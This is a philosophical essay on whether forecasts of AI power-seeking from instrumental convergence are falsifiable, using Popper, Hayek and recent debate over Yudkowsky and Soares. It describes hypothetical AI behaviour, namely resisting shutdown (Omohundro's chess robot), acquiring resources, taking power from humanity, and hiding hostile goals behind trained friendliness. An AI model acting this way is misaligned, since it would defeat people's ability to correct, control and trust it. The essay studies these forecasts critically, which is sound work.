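# Is instrumental convergence unfalsifiable? Power-seeking forecasts and the low empirical content of pattern predictions

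## What instrumental convergence claims and what makes a claim testable

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as survival, resources and power. An agent here is any system that chooses its actions to bring something about. Writers on AI risk use the claim to make power-seeking forecasts, predictions that sufficiently capable AI agents will try to gain or keep power in ways nobody intended, whatever task they were built for. Critics usually call these forecasts unfalsifiable, meaning that no behaviour of an AI system could count against them.

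The charge of unfalsifiability matters in practice because politicians have acted on these forecasts before anyone could run a decisive test. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the forecasts, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) points to the summit on AI risk that British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023 and to SB 1047, a bill that the California legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed.

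### Final and instrumental goals

A woman saves money every month for a flight to see her grandchildren. Seeing them is her final goal, the thing she wants for its own sake. The flight and the savings are instrumental goals, which she wants only as means, so she would stop caring about air fares if the family moved in next door. Her neighbour is saving to open a bakery. A stranger who knew nothing about either of them could guess that both would rather have more money than less. Instrumental convergence extends that guess from people to agents in general, and from money to a short list of other useful things.

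The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro drew up the first influential list of "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. The list appeared in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in conference proceedings early in 2008. He argued that goal-seeking systems would model their own operation and improve themselves. Self-improving systems would work out their goals and express them as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. They would come close to the rational agent of economics textbooks and protect their utility function from modification. They would also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

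Omohundro's standing example is a robot that plays chess, and *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the derivation in a few steps. The robot picks whichever actions are most likely to serve its goal of playing chess. It can't play once someone switches it off, so by its own measure allowing this is a very bad option, and it will act to prevent it. Space, time, energy and matter would help it play, so it will try to get more of them, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts on the way. The same argument applies to almost any simple goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) calls the exceptions "perverse", such as the goal of turning oneself off. Omohundro thinks such goals are irrelevant to most real systems.

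The name and the most quoted wording come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Certain means, wrote Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he took this to imply that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. That leaves open what the agent wants, so a vastly intelligent agent might care about nothing except the decimals of pi. He discussed five kinds of convergent goal:

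- self-preservation, since an agent that still exists next year can work on its goal next year;
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals unaltered, since a future self with other goals would not serve the present ones;
- cognitive enhancement, since better reasoning makes for better decisions;
- technological perfection, the search for more efficient ways to turn inputs into what the agent values;
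- resource acquisition.

Omohundro wrote that certain drives will appear in AI systems of any design. Bostrom wrote about goals that many agents are likely to pursue, and he listed exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise credible to others, skip learning when it can ask reliable experts, or gain nothing by expanding if rivals have already taken everything within reach. Bostrom also discussed superintelligence, meaning an agent whose reasoning far exceeds any human's. He warned that even if we can expect such an agent to pursue the five goals, we cannot expect to know which actions it will choose, because it may think of plans that would never occur to a person. Much of the later argument about testability concerns how much a prediction rules out when it describes an agent's general conduct but not its particular actions.

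### Three claims under one name

Bostrom's formulation moves from what is useful to what agents will do, and forecasters then move from there to what will happen to humanity. Thorstad separates the stages, and the dispute is hard to follow without doing the same. The three claims are:

1. Power is useful for many final goals.
2. A capable agent will therefore seek power.
3. AI systems built in the coming years will seek it on a scale that disempowers people.

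The first of these is the weak version of instrumental convergence and the third is the strong one. All three use "power" loosely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) counts acquiring resources, proliferating and avoiding shutdown as power-seeking, while some mathematical work defines power as how well an agent can expect to do, averaged over many possible goals.

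Few people dispute the weak version, which Ngo and his co-authors illustrate with a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead." They add the important qualification that survival is useful to the coffee-fetcher only until the errand is done. To predict that an agent will try to survive for decades, one has to assume it has a goal that spans long periods or large scales, and they give separate arguments for expecting AI systems to acquire such goals.

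Thorstad objects to the second claim because agents have more than one goal. He writes that money would help him with many of the things he wants, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Whether an agent pursues something useful depends on how much doing so would conflict with its other values. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh reach a similar conclusion about Omohundro's paper in *AI prediction case study 5*. They find it nearly certain that AI systems of a generic design could develop the drives he describes, but think he did not defend the assumptions needed to say that such systems very likely would.

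The strong version also specifies how much power AI agents will seek and, in its best-known form, by when. Thorstad illustrates the gap between the second and third claims by noting that most people seek some money, few commit robbery for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument, by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Agents with the intended goals will be much harder to build than agents that merely look attractive to deploy, some of the faulty ones will seek power over humans, and the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost control. Each of these steps could be false even if the weak version is true, so even good evidence for the weak version is only a small part of a case for the strong one.

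### What makes a claim testable

The terms of the dispute come from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must be able to conflict with experience. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. This is a logical property, so a falsifiable claim may be true, and nobody need have made the observation or even be able to make it. Popper called the observations that would contradict a theory its potential falsifiers, and said that the theory "forbids" them. A theory's empirical content is how much it forbids, and a theory that forbids more tells us more about the world. Popper also developed ways to compare theories by their empirical content.

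Suppose three forecasters predict tomorrow afternoon's weather in Bergen. The first predicts that between 8 and 12 millimetres of rain will fall into the harbour gauge between noon and six, so a reading of 3 or 20 millimetres would refute the forecast. The second predicts unsettled weather. Neither reading would refute that, and showers or gusts with an hour of sun would both fit it. Even after a still, cloudless afternoon, she might point to a front gathering offshore, and her listeners could not agree on whether she had been wrong, because she never said what would not count as unsettled. The third predicts that some rain will fall. Only a dry gauge would refute this forecast, and a dry gauge is unlikely in Bergen, so its empirical content is low but not zero. Much of the dispute over power-seeking forecasts is about whether they resemble the second forecast or the third.

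Even the sharp forecaster needs more than her theory of the atmosphere. She also has to assume that her pressure readings were right and that the gauge works. These are auxiliary assumptions, which are needed to derive a prediction from a theory, and any of them may be wrong when the prediction fails. If the gauge is dry at six o'clock, she may say that a bird has nested in the funnel, which is a legitimate explanation as long as someone can check the funnel.

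The prediction that Omohundro's chess robot will resist being unplugged depends on more than its goal of playing good chess. The goal must also cover future games, and the robot must understand what the plug does, have some means of resisting, expect them to work, and care about nothing else that would outweigh the lost games. If the robot doesn't resist, a defender of the theory can give up any one of these assumptions and keep the rest. Armstrong and his co-authors identified other assumptions in Omohundro's paper, including that realistic AI agents are similar enough for general claims about them to mean anything, and that an agent would be willing to sacrifice everything else to its goal.

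Omohundro included another proviso in his definition of drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". If a system shows no such tendency, someone may have counteracted it. Developers now routinely train their models to accept human oversight, so this explanation is nearly always available. The proviso doesn't prevent testing if we can find out, independently of how the model behaves, what the developers did to it and whether that should have been enough. Without such a check, the proviso could be used to explain away any result.

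### Four complaints in one word

In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) wrote that Marx's theory of history and the theories of the psychoanalysts seemed to their followers to explain everything. "Whatever happened always confirmed it", he wrote, and the followers blamed other people's disbelief on class interest or untreated repressions. The passage mixes a fault in the theories with a fault in the people who hold them. In the argument over AI, "unfalsifiable" can express any of four complaints.

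1. **The claim forbids nothing.** This is the literal sense, and the most serious. Armstrong and his co-authors note that one can explain any sequence of decisions as the maximising of some utility function, possibly a very odd one, so that calling an agent a utility maximiser is by itself uninformative. If "this agent seeks power for the sake of its goals" were equally elastic, no conduct could contradict it. The complaint fails as soon as someone names one possible observation that the claim rules out.

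2. **The claim forbids something that nobody can check yet.** A forecast about agents far more capable than any in existence may be perfectly definite and still have to wait. Ngo and his co-authors concede that caution is in order when reasoning about things no one has cleanly observed. They defend doing it anyway, on the ground that new abilities can surface in neural networks with little warning and that analysis which starts after the harm comes too late. The complaint concerns timing, and it puts a forecast in the same position as an astronomer's prediction of a comet's return in sixty years.

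3. **Its holders explain away every failure.** Here the fault lies in conduct, and a claim with plenty of potential falsifiers can suffer from it. Armstrong and his co-authors had offered human beings as a counterexample to Omohundro: some people avoid improving their reasoning, and some sacrifice mental ability to other pleasures. A reader replied under their post that to give up a means for the sake of an end is just what one should expect of an agent with goals, as when people spend their earnings on a holiday. The reply is fair. But if every neglected instrumental goal counts as the price of something the agent wanted more, human behaviour can no longer count for or against the theory, unless its holders fix in advance which trades would surprise them.

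4. **The claim is too vague to tell.** Thorstad observes that few versions of the power-seeking argument discuss at any length what power is. On the mathematical definition, an agent that puts itself in the best position to benefit humanity is seeking power. Suppose a model asks for more computing time to finish a job for a user. One reader will log a confirmation and another will log nothing, and neither has misread the forecast. The remedy is to define the terms before looking at the result.

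The four complaints apply to the three claims to different degrees. The weak version is about what would help an agent. Researchers can check it mostly by working through goals and situations on paper, so an AI system's behavior is little evidence for or against it. Carlsmith's form of the strong version, which sets a deadline of 2070, would be wrong if people had built powerful agents in large numbers by then and none had tried to take power from humans, but testing it requires a long wait. Experimenters can hope to test only the second claim, that a capable agent will seek power, on present systems. All four complaints apply to that claim because so much depends on which systems count as capable and which acts count as seeking power.

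## Popper's measure of content and Hayek's defence of pattern predictions

Anyone could rank the three forecasters in Bergen by eye according to how much they ruled out. Popper (1959) tried to make such rankings exact in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. One chapter treats falsifiability as a matter of degree, which makes room for theories that forbid something, but not much. Friedrich Hayek later defended theories of this kind, largely in Popper's vocabulary.

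### Comparing theories by what they forbid

We cannot compare the content of theories by counting the observations each one forbids, because every theory that forbids anything forbids infinitely many. A theory that forbids a dry gauge at six o'clock also forbids a dry gauge at six o'clock with one ferry in the harbour, with two ferries in the harbour, and so on. Popper proposed two other ways to compare content.

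One is to ask whether everything that would refute theory B would also refute theory A. If so, and if some further observation would refute A alone, then A has the greater empirical content. Popper illustrated this with four conceivable laws about closed orbits:

- p: all heavenly bodies move in circles;
- q: all planets move in circles;
- r: all heavenly bodies move in ellipses;
- s: all planets move in ellipses.

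A circle is an ellipse whose two axes are equal, so an orbit that isn't an ellipse isn't a circle either. Anything that refuted q, r or s would therefore refute p as well. The law p has the most content because it covers the most bodies and describes their paths most narrowly, and s has the least. The method doesn't rank q against r, because a planet on a long, thin ellipse would refute q but not r, while a comet on an egg-shaped path would refute r but not q.

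Popper's other method can sometimes help when this one gives no answer. It compares theories by their dimension, which is the largest number d such that no set of d observations of a given kind can conflict with the theory. A theory with a lower dimension is easier to refute.

Suppose the observations are measured positions of a planet in a known plane. A circle obeys the equation $(x-a)^2+(y-b)^2=r^2$, which has three unknowns: the two coordinates of the centre and the radius. Leaving aside special arrangements, such as three points in a straight line, exactly one circle passes through any three positions, so refuting a circular orbit takes at least four. An ellipse has five unknowns (the two coordinates of the centre, the lengths of both axes and the angle of tilt), so five positions fix it and refutation takes six.

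Suppose an astronomer records a planet at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The only circle through these points has radius 1 and its centre at the origin. A fourth sighting at (0, −0.5) is off that circle, so it refutes the hypothesis that the orbit is circular. Infinitely many ellipses pass through all four points, so her colleague, who thinks the orbit is an ellipse, has not yet risked being refuted.

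Popper also pointed out that the more a theory forbids, the lower its logical probability. The forecast of some rain is more likely to come true than the forecast in millimetres because it is less informative. A scientist who wanted only to be right would end up with statements that forbid nothing. Popper gave these a falsifiability of 0, and gave self-contradictions, which forbid everything, a 1. Empirical claims lie in between, but he thought it arbitrary to give each of them a number. Economists have since constructed numerical measures for theories of choice. Popper's rule was to prefer the theory that researchers can test most severely.

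Popper, crediting the physicist Philipp Frank, noted an obstacle to testing that matters a good deal for Hayek. A very general law, such as the conservation of energy, tends to become a tautology unless a few measurements can establish the starting conditions. If nobody can measure all the places where energy might have gone, an apparent loss never has to count against the law.

### Theories that fit every case

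Popper had met theories in Vienna in 1919 that he came to think had no potential falsifiers. One was the psychology of Alfred Adler, who explained much of human conduct by feelings of inferiority. Popper was helping Adler, who ran guidance clinics for children in the working-class districts. Popper once described to him a case that did not seem particularly Adlerian, and Adler analysed it easily, although he had never seen the child. Popper asked how he could be so sure. "Because of my thousandfold experience," said Adler. Popper answered that with this new case the experience had presumably become "thousand-and-one-fold".

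He then imagined two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian can explain both by feelings of inferiority. The murderer needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime, and the rescuer that he dared to attempt a rescue. A Freudian can explain the murderer by repression and the rescuer by sublimation. Popper could think of no human act that either theory could not explain. He came to see this as the weakness of the theories, though their admirers thought it was the best argument for them.

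The example works because the analyst infers the inferiority feelings from the act they are supposed to explain. If he first had to measure them with a test that made no reference to drowning children, and then predict which of the two men would jump in, his theory could fail. The fault lies both in the theory and in how he uses it. Popper similarly concluded in a footnote that only observations made as tests can support a theory, and that people must agree beforehand which observations would refute it. He doubted that analysts had ever discussed such criteria for psychoanalysis as a whole, and he suspected that concepts like "ambivalence" would make agreement very hard.

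In the lecture, Popper granted that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly, and that their ideas might one day belong to a testable psychology. He thought Marx's theory of history was different because some of its early predictions were testable and turned out false. By his account, its followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree, which shows that a theory can lose content it once had.

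### Hayek's pattern predictions

Hayek was an Austrian-born economist and a close friend of Popper, who dedicated to him the book that contains the Adler story, *Conjectures and Refutations*. Hayek accepted that a scientific theory must be able to fail, but he worked in a field where most theories leave a great deal open, and he disputed that every science should aim at predictions as sharp as those of physics. In *Degrees of Explanation* (1955) he complained that discussions of scientific method had relied almost entirely on the example of classical physics.

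People readily call it a prediction to say that the moon will be full tomorrow at sixteen seconds past 5.22, but they hesitate to call it one to say that the moon will not be full tomorrow. Hayek described this as only a difference of degree, in a passage from the 1955 essay reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017). Both statements exclude something that an observer could see.

Hayek developed the point in *The theory of complex phenomena*, published in 1964 in a volume of essays in Popper's honour. A mineralogist who predicts that the crystals of some mineral will be hexagonal has not described any particular crystal, but she can still be wrong. Hayek called this kind of prediction a pattern prediction. He also used the example of a rug. If someone predicts that it will have a regular pattern, a plain rug would refute him, even if he could not have named any of the rug's colours.

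Hayek thought that in biology, psychology and economics, researchers often cannot go from predicting a pattern to predicting its particulars, as they usually can in the physical sciences. He called a phenomenon complex when a model needs many variables to reproduce its characteristic pattern. Large numbers alone would not prevent prediction, because a physicist can describe a gas by averages without tracking each molecule. But in an organism or a market, the outcome depends on how the elements are connected, and averages leave that information out. Fully specific predictions would require facts about each element that nobody can collect.

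Hayek's example was the system of equations that economists since Léon Walras have used to relate all prices to all quantities. The equations would yield every price if someone could supply all the data, but nobody can. Vilfredo Pareto, one of the founders of the theory, had called it absurd to assume otherwise. Hayek said that such a theory has to remain "algebraic", and that the equations themselves become the end result of the work.

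A smaller case from ecology, which is not Hayek's, shows how much an algebraic theory can still exclude. Let H be the number of hares in a forest and L the number of lynx that eat them:

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=aH-bHL,\qquad \frac{dL}{dt}=cHL-mL$$

Here a is the rate at which hares multiply without lynx, and m is the rate at which lynx die off without hares. The constants b and c measure how much encounters between the two reduce the hare population and increase the lynx population. An ecologist who knows none of these four numbers cannot forecast how long a cycle will last. If she learned that a is 0.5 and m is 0.8 per year, she could work out that small swings take about ten years. But even without the numbers, she can forecast that the two populations will rise and fall in turn, with the hares peaking first, unless they start in exact balance. When the hares peak, the lynx are still well fed and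 multiplying, so the lynx peak later. Records in which the lynx regularly peaked first would contradict the theory, whatever the constants are.

In his 1964 essay, Hayek conceded that a theory that predicts only patterns is, in Popper's terms, "one of small empirical content", because its predictions are compatible with a great many particular circumstances. He wrote that scientists should make their theories as falsifiable as they can, but must also push into fields where falsifiability declines as they advance. He called this decline "the price we have to pay". Fernandez, writing in *Análise Econômica* (2002), quotes these passages at length, along with one from 1955 in which Hayek separated how much a theory leaves open from how well founded it is. He argued that pattern predictions are more uncertain only in that they cover less, and that what they do cover may be just as certain. Popper's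 link between content and probability supports this argument, but it also means that a pattern prediction that comes true deserves less credit than a sharp one, because it was less likely to fail.

Many of these predictions are negative. An economist may show that two aims are incompatible without being able to forecast what will happen if a government pursues either. An anthropologist may state that certain institutions never occur together. Hayek thought such knowledge useful in practice because it keeps people from pursuing aims they cannot achieve together.

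Hayek's Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), gives his plainest illustration of pattern predictions, a ball game between players of about equal skill. If we knew each player's state of attention and the condition of his heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, we could probably predict the result. Nobody can find out these facts, so the result cannot be predicted scientifically. A spectator who knows the rules can still predict which kinds of action to expect and which not to. Hayek called such predictions "a second best" but insisted that they are falsifiable.

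Hayek applied this to his own explanation of unemployment, which he held arises when wages and prices don't match the way demand is distributed among different goods. No one can calculate the wages that would remove it. He argued that the account could still be false, and that a general rise in wages that did not lead to unemployment, with a constant supply of money, would show it. This is a proper potential falsifier, since it includes the relevant condition that the money supply is constant.

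The rest of the lecture shows how this defence can go too far. Hayek opposed the theory that governments can secure full employment by keeping up total demand. He admitted that it was probably the only theory of unemployment with strong quantitative evidence, but still regarded it as false. He preferred "true but imperfect knowledge" to exact knowledge that was likely to be wrong. Popper's rule is to prefer the more testable theory until it fails. The two positions don't conflict when a vague theory is the only one in its field, because a precise theory of orbits is not a rival to a theory of markets. Where a more precise rival exists, anyone who prefers the vaguer theory has to show that the rival has failed, however confident they are in the vaguer one.

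Hayek's confidence came partly from a separate argument that does not directly depend on falsifiability. In a passage of his 1955 essay, reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2019), he argues that conclusions drawn from a combination of well-established hypotheses are valuable even when we cannot test the conclusions themselves. Engineers rely on this reasoning when they trust a bridge of a new design. The argument is sound to the extent that researchers have tested the separate hypotheses and combining them introduces nothing untested. In economics, and wherever else the outcome depends on how the parts interact, the doubt is usually about the combination.

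Hayek warned in 1955 that in such fields bad theories would be slow to disappear, that no decisive experiment would settle disputes between rival theories, and that there would be no safeguard even against quackery. The only remedy he knew was to stay alert to the risk. In his Nobel lecture he again acknowledged special difficulties in eliminating bad theories, but there he used the word "charlatanism" for the opposite fault, claiming more precision than a field allows. A defender of pattern predictions who quotes only the lecture therefore omits the 1955 warning, which counts against the defence.

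### Natural selection as the test case

Hayek needed an example of a theory that forbids little but that nobody would call unscientific. He chose evolution by natural selection, which he thought was probably the best illustration of a valuable theory whose details "we can never fill in". In his 1964 account, the central claim is that organisms that reproduce, pass on variations and compete for survival will in time develop into a great variety of forms, adapted to their surroundings and to one another. Biologists could not have used this claim to predict a particular species, such as the giraffe.

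The theory of evolution permits a great deal. Hayek remarked that if biologists had discovered that humans and apes descend from very different ancestors and merely came to resemble each other, this would have refuted one application of the theory but not the theory itself. He wrote that the theory would be refuted if mares suddenly began to bear foals with wings, or if cutting off a hind paw in generation after generation of dogs eventually led to puppies being born without it.

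Hayek granted that the theory of evolution permits a wide range of outcomes, but he thought the range it forbids is much wider. In his view, we overlook this only because we seldom imagine all the creatures that will never appear. He was right, but by Popper's own argument every theory that forbids anything forbids infinitely many things, so the variety of absent animals cannot measure the theory's content. It matters more whether the theory forbids something that people would otherwise have expected, and Popper counted a confirmation only if the prediction was risky in this sense. The absence of winged foals doesn't meet this standard, because a farmer who has never heard of Darwin doesn't expect them either. Hayek partly anticipated this objection. He replied that common sense may lead us to rule out very strange animals but is not enough to determine exactly which variations are possible.

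The dogs are the better example, because many nineteenth-century naturalists, including Darwin, expected some bodily changes in the parents to reach the offspring. For the same reason, though, the example tests a theory of heredity more than it tests natural selection. Selection could still operate among animals that inherited amputations. To derive a prohibition from Darwin's general idea, Hayek had to add an auxiliary assumption about what parents can pass on. That is normal scientific practice, but it means that some of the content he credited to the pattern belongs to the assumption.

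Popper was harder on the theory for a time. In his 1974 autobiography he described Darwinism as a metaphysical research programme, meaning a framework that helps scientists devise testable theories but is not testable itself. He asked readers to imagine that explorers found exactly three species of bacteria on Mars. A Darwinist would explain that only these three were well enough adapted to survive. If the explorers found one species, or none, the explanation would be the same. Popper inferred that Darwinism does not really predict the variety of life, the pattern that Hayek had put at the centre.

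Popper took this back in a lecture at Cambridge in 1977, where he said that natural selection can be formulated so that it is far from tautological. In a bold version, all the features of organisms result from natural selection. This is testable, and it is false, because some features have other causes. A modest version, on which selection explains a large share of adaptations, survives but is harder to refute. The name "natural selection" therefore covers claims with very different amounts of content, and Hayek's two refuting observations do not settle which one a biologist is defending at a given moment.

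### How small the content can get

Hayek left it unclear how vague a pattern prediction may become before it stops being one. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* (Scheall 2015) works out an answer from Hayek's writings. It places predictions on a scale from 0, for those that rule out nothing, to 1, for those that rule out every possible event in their field except one. To make a prediction of degree 1, a scientist must know every parameter that influences the outcome and its value at the time in question, and there may be very many parameters.

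She may fall short in two ways. Under what Scheall calls the data problem, she knows every parameter that matters but lacks the values. Her prediction then has a degree between 0 and 1, which rises as she fills in values. Hayek usually described this situation. Under the theory problem, some of the parameters are missing from the theory itself, so even complete data would not yield a precise prediction. Hayek never set out this problem, but Scheall finds it implied in an essay on specialisation, where Hayek remarked that hardly any social event falls within a single discipline.

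With some parameters missing, the theory yields only part of the pattern. If enough are missing, it yields nothing of interest and the degree drops to 0. In the forest example, an ecologist who lacks the four constants is missing data. If a disease is also killing the lynx and her equations have no term for it, her theory is incomplete too. The difference matters when the lynx peak first. Better counts of the animals would help with missing data, but if a parameter is missing, her equations may be the wrong ones, and she may not know that anything is missing.

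Scheall also shows that there is not always a general way to tell which of two theories forbids more. One theory may include all the relevant parameters but have no data on them, while its rival includes only a few but has full data on each. Parameters also differ in importance, since an economist who knows no history will probably explain more about prices than a historian who knows no economics.

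Scheall argues that pattern predictions are falsifiable. Any prediction of positive degree rules out at least one event, and observing that event would count as a falsification. The falsification would not be conclusive, though, because a scientist can always save a theory by adding an assumption, as Popper stressed. Scheall makes an exception for predictions of degree 1, which he thinks rule out all such rescues. This looks like a slip, because even when a prediction leaves only one event possible, a defender can still blame a contrary observation on a faulty instrument.

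His account also gives no rule for when to stop blaming other factors and reject the theory. He notes that when experience contradicts our opinion about some social event, the scientific theory behind it is not necessarily at fault, because it supplied only a small part of the grounds for the opinion. That is fair in a single case, but if it holds in every case, there is always another parameter to blame, and a prediction that is falsifiable to some degree on paper is not falsifiable in practice. Someone has to be able to check for the missing factor independently, as with the bird's nest in the rain gauge.

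### How Popperian Hayek was

Historians of economics disagree about how far Hayek accepted Popper's view of science, which affects how to read his concession about small content. *Friedrich A. Hayek, Karl R. Popper, and the Epistemic Role of Fallible Knowledge* (Telles 2024) retraces the dispute. Terence Hutchison argued in 1981 that Hayek changed sides in an address to the London Economic Club in November 1936. On his account, Hayek became a Popperian after having followed his mentor Ludwig von Mises, who held that the basic propositions of economics were certain without any appeal to experience. A footnote on the first page of the printed address lends this some support. Hayek wrote there that economists could in principle verify certain conclusions, added "or rather falsification", and referred to Popper's book.

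Bruce Caldwell replied that Hayek had never accepted Mises's doctrine, and that Popper had little influence on what Hayek wrote about the method of the social sciences. Telles judges that the archives and texts largely support Caldwell. He suggests that Popper and Hayek, who were friends, shared a general belief that all human knowledge is fallible rather than a rule about testing. Telles also doubts that Hayek held strictly to Popper's method, because Hayek readily accepted that better theories of complex matters are often harder to test.

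Hayek may also have influenced Popper. Fernandez argues that Popper at first expected the social sciences to make specific predictions, as the natural sciences do, but had moved close to Hayek's more modest demand by the late 1960s. In *A Hayekian Explanation of Hayek's Epistemic Turn*, Scheall suggests that Hayek's disappointment with his own work on business cycles led him towards an approach "less susceptible to the same disappointment". This could be a lesson learned from failure or a retreat from risk, but the motive does not determine whether the approach is sound.

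Whether Hayek's defence succeeds depends little on who influenced whom. In his Nobel lecture, Hayek thanked Popper for a test of what we may accept as scientific, and he was sure that some widely accepted doctrines would fail it. Since he used the test against other doctrines, he could hardly exempt pattern predictions from it.

### The conditions of the defence

A pattern prediction passes Popper's test only if the forecaster states beforehand the circumstances in which the pattern will appear, and others can check those circumstances without waiting to see whether it does. Hayek's falsifier for his theory of unemployment meets this condition, since statisticians can establish that wages have risen and the money supply has stayed constant before they count the unemployed. His statement that a well-functioning market brings supply and demand into balance fails it if the balance is the only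 sign that the market is functioning well. The claim that the fittest survive also fails it, unless biologists can judge fitness by something other than survival.

The prediction must also exclude something, and observers must be able to agree when the excluded thing has happened. Popper thought a test has to end in statements so easy to check that investigators are likely to accept or reject them together. Hayek's example of a spectator at a ball game shows how easily one can skip this step. After a few minutes the spectator knows which game he is watching, but so far he has predicted nothing, because he has only matched a set of rules to what the players did. Once he announces that it is football, he has excluded certain events, such as a forward picking up the ball and running the length of the field with it while play goes on. If that happens and nobody on the pitch objects, his forecast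 has failed, even if he then correctly decides that the game is rugby.

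## The case that power-seeking forecasts fit any behaviour

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is the fullest recent argument that forecasts of AI catastrophe rule nothing out. All three writers founded Mechanize, an AI company that is trying to automate software engineering and, in the long run, "all valuable work in the economy". They begin by remarking that their critics expect this work to "destroy the world". Because the people they criticise call such work dangerous, the founders have a motive to reject the forecasts, as several readers objected. Barnett replied that he had argued publicly against the case for AI risk since 2023, before he intended to start a company. His motives don't affect whether anyone can test the forecasts.

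The essay criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. Barnett and his co-founders summarise the book as arguing that AI systems trained by methods like today's will have preferences very unlike ours and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The "alien drives" thesis is about final goals. Instrumental convergence is needed only to explain why strange goals would lead AI systems to kill everyone, and the essay never mentions it by name.

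Readers responded to the essay mainly on two forums. On LessWrong, the user S.K. copied it out with comments between the paragraphs. Vasco Grilo reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, where a long argument followed.

### Forecasts about systems that do not exist yet

Barnett and his co-founders ask for a theory with evidence behind it, not for an existing hostile superintelligence as proof. If a theory of how AI training works makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". By "functionally", they concede that some observation could refute the theory, so their complaint is that nobody can check it yet. We trust an astronomer's forecast of a comet before it arrives because earlier comets came back on time. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence will have no comparable earlier cases. On their account, people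 can test methods for making AI safe only while it is too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work the first time on an AI that could.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. If a person can already think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers, that is some reason to fear that a superhuman model will think of it too. This answers anyone who demands to see the catastrophe first, but the essay does not demand that, and the premises still need testing. One premise is that training produces goals other than the intended ones, and researchers can look for evidence of this because developers train new systems constantly. Even a valid argument gives its conclusion no more support than its premises have, just as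 Hayek's engineers can trust an untried bridge only because someone has tested the steel.

S.K. answered a more specific point from Barnett and his co-founders. They had written that millions of people use AI systems every day and that we "rarely, if ever" catch one plotting to kill everyone, although the book's theory would most naturally predict it. S.K. replied that no known model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model that tried would gain nothing. This is a good answer, because an agent that wants power as a means has reason to grab it only if it expects to succeed. But it also makes the most plentiful evidence there is, the peaceful behaviour of current models, uninformative about the theory.

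The founders weaken their own charge when they argue that developers will be able to fix problems as they arise. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut off but couldn't conquer the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others. If so, power-seeking forecasts have observable consequences during that stage. Yudkowsky and Soares could deny this only by holding that weaker systems teach us nothing about stronger ones. They come close in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the book's website, where they warn against assuming that lessons from today's large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) will carry over to superintelligence. But on the same page they offer the misconduct of today's models as evidence for their theory, and they can do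 both only if they say which lessons carry over.

### The coworker's cookies

Yudkowsky and Soares call LLMs "noisy sources of evidence". They write that we learn little from a model's claim to be friendly, because its makers trained it until it said such things. Many different goals could lead an AI to act nicely, and most of them would turn out badly in a much more powerful system.

Barnett and his co-founders reply that one could reason like this about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous, or may be planning to poison everyone. Many goals could lead a person to share food, and one could even say that most of them are not generous. We still eat the cookies, because nothing in particular suggests poison. If friendly conduct fits a hidden hostile goal as easily as a friendly one, no amount of it can count against the theory. This argument is an informal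 version of a mathematical result about goals and behaviour, and a form of the objection that the power-seeking claim rules out no behaviour.

S.K. suggests at this point that later training may aim less at helpfulness and more at success, and cites a reviewer's description of one Google model as sociopathic, but this does not address the logic. Yudkowsky and Soares give a better reply in the passage being criticized, which is that nobody trained the coworker to bring cookies. If a manager had fired every employee who didn't bring cookies, the cookies would be very weak evidence of anyone's generosity.

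A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Friendly talk from a system trained to talk that way is very probable whether its goals are good or bad, so the ratio is close to 1 and the talk is weak evidence either way. Our judgement then depends mostly on how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand, and neither side has much evidence about that. We know from long experience that poisoners are rare among coworkers, but we have no such experience of minds produced by training. Counting possible goals, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, doesn't tell us which of them training tends to produce.

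They also propose a way out. An AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with odd drives that usually coincide with helping will both behave well on an ordinary day, so they say we should look at edge cases, meaning strange or high-pressure situations. This is a real test, provided that it can come out either way. Suppose someone thinks the two kinds of AI equally likely, and expects misconduct under pressure with probability 0.8 from the odd one and 0.4 from the helpful one. If the model misbehaves, the probability that it is the odd one rises from one half to

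$$\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.4\times0.5}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

If it behaves well, the same probability must fall to

$$\frac{0.2\times0.5}{0.2\times0.5+0.6\times0.5}=\frac{1}{4}.$$

Someone who moves up to two thirds after misconduct and stays at one half after good conduct has made a mistake in arithmetic.

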